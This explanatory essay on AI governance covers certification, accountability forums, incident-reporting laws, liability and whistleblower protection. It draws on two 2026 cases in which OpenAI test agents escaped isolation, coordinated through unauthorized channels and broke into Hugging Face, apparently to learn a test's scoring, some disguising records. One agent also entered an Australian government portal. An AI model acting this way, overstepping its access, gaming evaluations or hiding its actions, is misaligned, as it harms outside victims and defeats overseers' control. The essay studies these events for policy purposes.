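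Two other assumptions limit the conclusions the model can support. It assumes that the regulator's funding depends on adoption, which might be true of a body funded by industry fees but not of an agency with a fixed budget from Congress. It also counts only harm to users. Someone who refuses to use a dangerous AI system could still die in an epidemic that another user caused with it, so consumer choice cannot replace binding rules against catastrophic risks.

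Alalawi and colleagues have not tested their predictions on real people, and they call for research that does. They also acknowledge that users in their model cannot choose between AI systems, that developers cannot move to a country with weaker rules, and that the model does not fully capture the race between companies. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models played the users, developers and regulators. Conditional trust seemed to make developers and regulators behave worse, the opposite of the original result. Language models are a doubtful substitute for people and agencies, but the experiment suggests that the benefits of conditional trust may depend on how the players make decisions.

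### Certification as a reason to trust

Few people have time to study a regulator's record. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that people could rely on independent certification instead, as car buyers rely on safety tests rather than the dealer's word. Without it, they say, AI resembles what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad and so pay less for all of them.

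Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a safe AI product and $40 for an unsafe one. The safe product costs $80 to make and the unsafe one $30. If half the products are safe and buyers cannot tell which, they will pay the average value, $70. Careful developers lose $10 on every sale and leave the market. A reliable certificate that adds $10 to the cost of each product would let them charge $100 and make a $10 profit.

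Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that companies have reason to keep quiet about their products' weaknesses, because documenting them helps competitors and anyone who wants to sue. When companies do publish safety information, readers cannot verify it, and even professional investors have difficulty judging it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, in which 73% thought that taking responsible AI seriously made a company more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% considered themselves good at assessing the risks.

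How much a certificate tells buyers depends on how reliable the certifier is. Suppose the certifier in the example approves every safe product and one in five unsafe ones. For every 100 safe products with a certificate there are 20 unsafe ones, so the average certified product is worth $90, which only just covers a careful developer's costs. If the certifier approves any more unsafe products, careful developers start losing money again. Buyers would also have to know the certifier's error rate to judge its certificates, and they usually don't.

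People in the industry already rely on assurances they cannot check. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK who worked with AI for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025). Ten described having to put "blind faith" in other companies' compliance, and two reported that auditors were under financial pressure to approve companies' compliance. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, so these numbers do not show how common the problem is. Assigning auditors at random could reduce the financial pressure, but buyers still would not know how often honest auditors miss faults.

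People eventually stop trusting a bad certifier of ordinary products because they see, for example, that the toasters it certified keep catching fire. They have no such evidence for catastrophic AI risks, because a certifier could approve dangerous models for years before one caused a disaster. A second body appointed to certify the first would have the same problem, unless it had an independent way to measure the first one's mistakes.

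A supervisor could measure how often a certifier misses faults by secretly submitting AI systems with known faults. A certifier that misses one fault in five would have only about a 1% chance of catching all 20 faults in a test. Publishing the results would help buyers decide whether to trust the certifier. But the supervisor can plant only faults that it knows how to create, so a certifier could catch every one and still miss a danger that nobody had anticipated.

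## Who answers when an AI system causes harm

Some AI systems will cause harm, however carefully people choose whom to trust. When one does, someone has to explain what went wrong to an institution that can act on it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of an American company and an Australian government agency. In both cases, OpenAI largely decided what outsiders would learn.

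### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the one politicians often use, which covers good government in general.

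The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a minister's resignation or a ruined reputation. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman who exposes waste, for example, usually has to leave any punishment to parliament.

Transparency alone does not make a developer accountable by this definition. A developer that publishes a long safety report gives a forum useful information, but it becomes accountable only if a particular body can question it about the report and act on the answers. Responsibility also differs from accountability. An engineer who stays up all night to fix a fault behaves responsibly even if nobody asks about it, and a company can accept responsibility in a press release without answering to anyone.

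The political scientist Staffan Lindberg complains that "actor" and "forum" are new names for old ideas, and that they blur the difference between accountability and other limits on power. He has a point about how broad the definition is. If bad publicity is a sufficient consequence, almost every famous company is accountable to journalists. With AI developers, it therefore helps to ask who could impose each consequence and whether the company could safely ignore it.

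### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got online and attacked Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI intended them to work separately. About 700 took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

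Hugging Face seems to have noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI's technical report says the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had no obvious legal duty to tell Hugging Face. American breach-notification laws mostly require an organization that loses personal data to warn the people affected, so the duty falls on the victim of a break-in rather than the intruder.

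OpenAI investigated itself and published the results. It also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spend six days at the company. METR took no payment, but its assessment mainly covered 7 to 13 July and did not establish when OpenAI first knew that its agents were misbehaving. The agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. OpenAI would be much more to blame if it knew this in May and carried on testing than if it found out in July.

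According to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, Senator Josh Hawley sent Sam Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". Hawley is a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

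Both forums were weak by Bovens's test. METR could ask questions and pass judgement, but only because OpenAI let it in, and no public body had to act on its findings. Hawley could embarrass the company, and Congress can compel witnesses to testify, but neither can fine a developer for a break-in. Hawley will also lose his chairmanship in January, when Democrats take the Senate, and his successor may have other interests.

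### The Medicare breach

As part of an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance system. It read non-public statistics and the names of internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it, whereas Services Australia found out only because OpenAI sent an email.

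The dates below come mostly from government emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged into a timeline.

- **18 June** (19 June in Australia): the agent enters the portal.
- **12 August:** by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach. It found the breach in a review of old test and training runs that followed the Hugging Face incident.
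- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a Services Australia address that receives security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** the agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** they confirm that the portal has a security weakness.
- **About 19 September:** the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

OpenAI took 55 days to discover the breach and another 29 to report it. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. No law set a deadline. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that companies could decide whether to tell anyone.

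The parliamentary hearing on 6 October came closest to what Bovens describes. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney, apologized and answered questions. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. But the committee could not punish the company, and Altman declined to appear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) suggests that his absence spared OpenAI some coverage, the main consequence the hearing could produce.

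The police could have gone further, but they told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government was partly responsible for the lack of a report, since it had promised in September to consider referring the case to the police. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, which goes too far because no court or police force has examined the question.

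### Whom to blame

Even if the police had investigated, they would have had trouble finding a culprit. Laws against hacking usually require intent, and OpenAI says it never intended the agent to enter the portal. The agent cannot go to prison or pay a fine. Several employees may have contributed, including those who designed the test, decided how closely to monitor it, or waited a month to send the email.

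When many people in an organization contribute to a harm, it is hard to tell who is responsible, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum such as a court or regulator can hold the whole organization to account, or its leader, or every member equally, or each person according to what they did. The last is the fairest, but it requires detailed evidence that the company usually controls. Punishing the organization is simpler, though its shareholders then pay for its managers' decisions.

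Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a "failure to prevent" offence that Australia is considering. A company would commit a crime if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm. They would have to show which steps were reasonable, and that is hard without an agreed standard for testing agents.

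On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027 to create an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties". Some headlines overstated what the review recommended on incident reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the relevant recommendation, which is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has promised such a rule, but the time limit is still undecided.

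### What other rules would have changed

The White House accord, an incident-reporting law and a licensing agency would each have affected the two cases differently.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | OpenAI's auditor and board would have examined the failed controls, but nobody would have had to tell Hugging Face | Better monitoring might have caught the agent sooner, but nobody would have had to tell Australia |
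| Incident-reporting law | A regulator would have heard within days of OpenAI's discovery | Australia could have heard up to 26 days earlier, if the law covered minor harm abroad |
| Licensing agency | It could have set conditions for the test and suspended OpenAI's licence afterwards | It could have done the same, but might have cared less about a foreign victim |

The companies signed the accord after both incidents. Bovens would count the accord's board committees as forums, because he allows a superior to serve as one. But a board committee answers to shareholders, and neither Hugging Face nor an Australian patient could question it.

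A reporting law would have helped most after OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. Services Australia would have heard by about 15 August under a 72-hour limit, or by 27 August under California's 15-day limit. Neither limit would have shortened the 55 days before the discovery. OpenAI's reason for waiting had some merit, because a hasty report may be wrong. European data protection law deals with this by requiring a first notice within 72 hours and letting the company supply details later.

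The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. SB 53, in force since January, mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify as deception of this kind, since some agents disguised records of what they had done, but the Medicare breach probably would not qualify. Even if it did, the report would go to California's emergency services office, which has no duty to pass it on to the Australian government.

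A reporting deadline that starts with discovery also gives companies a reason not to look, since a developer that never searched would have nothing to report and would avoid the cost of searching. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review its old records, and it has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide.

A company that does find something may still prefer to keep quiet. Suppose, with invented figures, that reporting an incident costs a developer $2 million in legal fees and lost business, and that outsiders would discover one concealed incident in 20. Concealment is then cheaper unless the penalty for it is above $40 million:

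Penalty needed = cost of reporting / chance of discovery = $2 million / 0.05 = $40 million

SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below this. Legislators can raise the penalty, make discovery more likely or reduce the consequences of reporting. Australia expects to give some protection from penalties to companies that report promptly. Similarly, pilots in the United States who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid punishment. Protection for failing to prevent an incident should be limited, or a careless company could escape every penalty by reporting on time.

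Licensing could have taken effect earlier than either of the other arrangements, but only if developers needed a licence to develop models as well as to release them, since both incidents happened in internal tests. A development licence could have required OpenAI to monitor its agents' outside connections in real time and keep the records for inspection. The licensing agency's staff might still have missed the Medicare breach, because they would have depended on much the same monitoring tools as OpenAI. The agency's main advantage would have been the power to suspend OpenAI's testing afterwards until it was satisfied with the company's explanation.

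An Australian licensing agency would have had less power over tests in the United States. Its strongest threat would have been to keep OpenAI's products out of Australia, which would also have hurt Australians who used them.

### The case that existing law is enough

Some opponents of new safety laws accept all these facts but think older laws can deal with them. The law covered negligence, fraud, defective products and unauthorized access to computers long before anyone built an AI agent. Courts apply these general rules to new technology without waiting for legislators to understand it. They also judge events that have already happened, so they don't have to predict harm as a regulator does.

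The economic argument for liability is that it makes developers use what they know. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is smaller than the expected harm it would prevent:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction in the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose stronger isolation for a test would cost $10 million and cut the chance of a $2 billion loss from 1% to 0.2%. The isolation would prevent $16 million of expected harm (0.8% × $2 billion). A developer that had to pay for the loss would buy it even if no regulator had thought of requiring it. The developer would also skip a $20 million precaution that prevented no more harm, which a rigid rule might force it to buy.

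Public officials also have some power under existing law. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The FTC can demand documents from companies and act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. This power could make some voluntary promises enforceable, because a developer that advertises a safety framework and secretly ignores it may be deceiving its customers.

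President Trump has created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate such work, and in October he chose Jay Clayton, his national intelligence director, to lead it. The force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. On this view, a small team that can call on the FTC, prosecutors and security agencies will respond faster than a new department, and Congress can fill any gap in the law once a real case exposes it.

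For many ordinary harms, this is a serious argument. If an AI system that handles a company's payments sends money to the wrong account, the victim knows about the loss, can prove it and can usually recover it. The FTC's power has clearer limits. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and a developer can reduce the risk of a deception case by promising less, as it can under SB 53. The Super Intelligence Force depends on the powers of other agencies, so it is unclear what it could do to a company that refused to cooperate.

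In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell identified the main conditions for liability to work. Victims must be able to bring and win their cases, and the people who cause harm must be able to pay. Cases involving advanced AI can fail both conditions.

### Proving that the AI caused the harm

A victim who sues for negligence normally has to show that the defendant's carelessness probably caused the harm, meaning a chance above 50%. Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year without a particular AI model and 130 with its help. The model causes 30 extra attacks, but for any one victim the chance that it was responsible is only 30 in 130, or 23%. If the victims have no further evidence, all 130 lose, and the developer pays nothing for the 30 attacks it caused. If the model raised the number of attacks to 250, the chance would be 60%. All 250 victims could win, and the developer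 would pay for 100 attacks that would have happened anyway.

Courts have sometimes adjusted the rules to avoid such results. In 1980, California's supreme court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share, because the women could not tell which company had made the pills. A similar rule for AI would make the developer in the first example pay 23% of each victim's loss. But someone would have to estimate how many attacks the model added, which would be difficult because criminals rarely say which model they used.

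Causation was easier to establish in the 2026 cases because OpenAI had records of what its agents did and admitted responsibility. But the records belonged to OpenAI, and Services Australia could hardly have sued over a breach it did not know about. A duty to keep records and report incidents would therefore make liability more effective, so supporters of existing law have a reason to accept at least this much new law.

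The Medicare breach also caused little damage, so there was little to sue for. Albanese called its direct effects minor. Courts compensate losses, but a near miss can reveal a serious weakness without causing any. A regulator could order a company to fix the weakness anyway.

### Harms too large to pay for

Liability, like self-interest, is a weaker deterrent when the damage could exceed the company's value, because the company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a $300 million safeguard reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents $1 billion of expected harm, and a court would find a developer negligent for omitting it. But if the developer is worth $100 billion, the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by only $100 million. The developer therefore has a financial reason to omit the safeguard, even if it is certain to lose the lawsuit.

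Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer could demand safeguards before it agreed to cover a developer. The American nuclear industry has had such a system since 1957. Each operator buys private insurance, and all of them must contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. But the insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at roughly that amount. No insurer is likely to offer an AI developer $1 trillion of cover, or to know what to charge for it.

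To get around this problem, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has suggested that courts could add punitive damages when a company causes a small harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe. The damages would reflect the risk of that catastrophe, so the company would pay for the risk while it still had the money. The Hugging Face break-in might suit this approach, since the same loss of control could have done far more damage elsewhere. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, and experts' estimates of such probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

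### Harms that money cannot repair

Some harms cannot be compensated, however much the company can pay. If the agent in Australia had copied patients' records and posted them online, a payment would not have made them private again. When someone dies, only their relatives can receive money. Supporters of liability can answer that the threat of payment still prevents some deaths, and that courts can order a company to stop before it does harm. But to get such an order, a claimant usually has to show that serious harm is likely and imminent, and outsiders rarely have that evidence about an unreleased model.

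Liability therefore suits harms that are moderate, traceable and repairable, but it is a poor substitute for prevention when the harm could be catastrophic. It can also work alongside a regulator. If complying with safety rules is not a complete defence in court, developers have a reason to fix dangers the rules overlook.

### Whistleblowers

All these arrangements depend on someone outside the company finding out what happened, and employees are often the only people who could tell them. In the reporting example, if a worker's willingness to speak raised the chance of discovery from 5% to 25%, the penalty needed to deter concealment would fall from $40 million to $8 million.

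Employees who speak out about an AI company can lose money. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company then dropped the condition and released former employees from it. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on X and said that the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. His post drew senators' attention, but it gave an opinion about the companies' priorities, and a regulator would get more use from a document recording when managers learned of a particular fault.

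SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. If employees who work on serious safety risks tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law, the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An OpenAI employee who wanted to warn Australia in August might have had no protection under this law, because the breach was small and possibly legal. Contractors and outside evaluators might not count as employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in 2025 that would protect more kinds of disclosure and stop companies from using contracts to waive the protection.

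Companies can reasonably worry that employees will leak trade secrets, raise false alarms, or reveal weaknesses that criminals might exploit. A secure channel to a government office with technical staff would reduce these risks, and legislators could protect reports to that office more strongly than posts on social media. The office would have to be independent enough for employees to trust it not to warn their managers.

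### Who holds the regulator to account

A regulator that receives secret reports and can stop a company's work also needs someone to answer to. Bovens describes several forums that a public body usually faces, including legislators, courts, auditors and the press. A court asks whether an order was legal, an auditor asks whether the agency spent its money well, and a legislator might ask why a factory in her district had to wait. Bovens calls these differing demands the problem of many eyes. Trying to satisfy every forum may make an agency slow and cautious, but if it answers to only one, it can do anything that forum approves of.

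The Super Intelligence Force is closer to the second danger, because the president chose its head and can replace him. A company can challenge a binding order in court, but it has little to challenge if the administration only makes a request, as it did with GPT-5.6. Congress can hold hearings, and the new Democratic majorities have more reason to do so than the Republicans they will replace. Their interest may fade if a Democrat becomes president.

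Australia's government only partly answered for its own conduct. It released almost 100 pages of correspondence at Senator Fatima Payman's request, which showed how slowly the warning had moved through the bureaucracy. But it withheld the full review, apparently for national security reasons, so outsiders cannot check deputy prime minister Richard Marles's statement that the review found Australia's cybersecurity to be "really good". Services Australia helped carry out the review, although its own security and slow response were among the things that needed examining. A developer that assesses its own model has the same conflict of interest.

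Parliament could reduce this problem when it writes the 2027 law. A separate inspector could review serious incidents, including the regulator's part in them, and report to a parliamentary committee that sees the secret material. The regulator could also publish how long it takes to act on each report, since a 72-hour deadline for companies would achieve little if officials then took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office.
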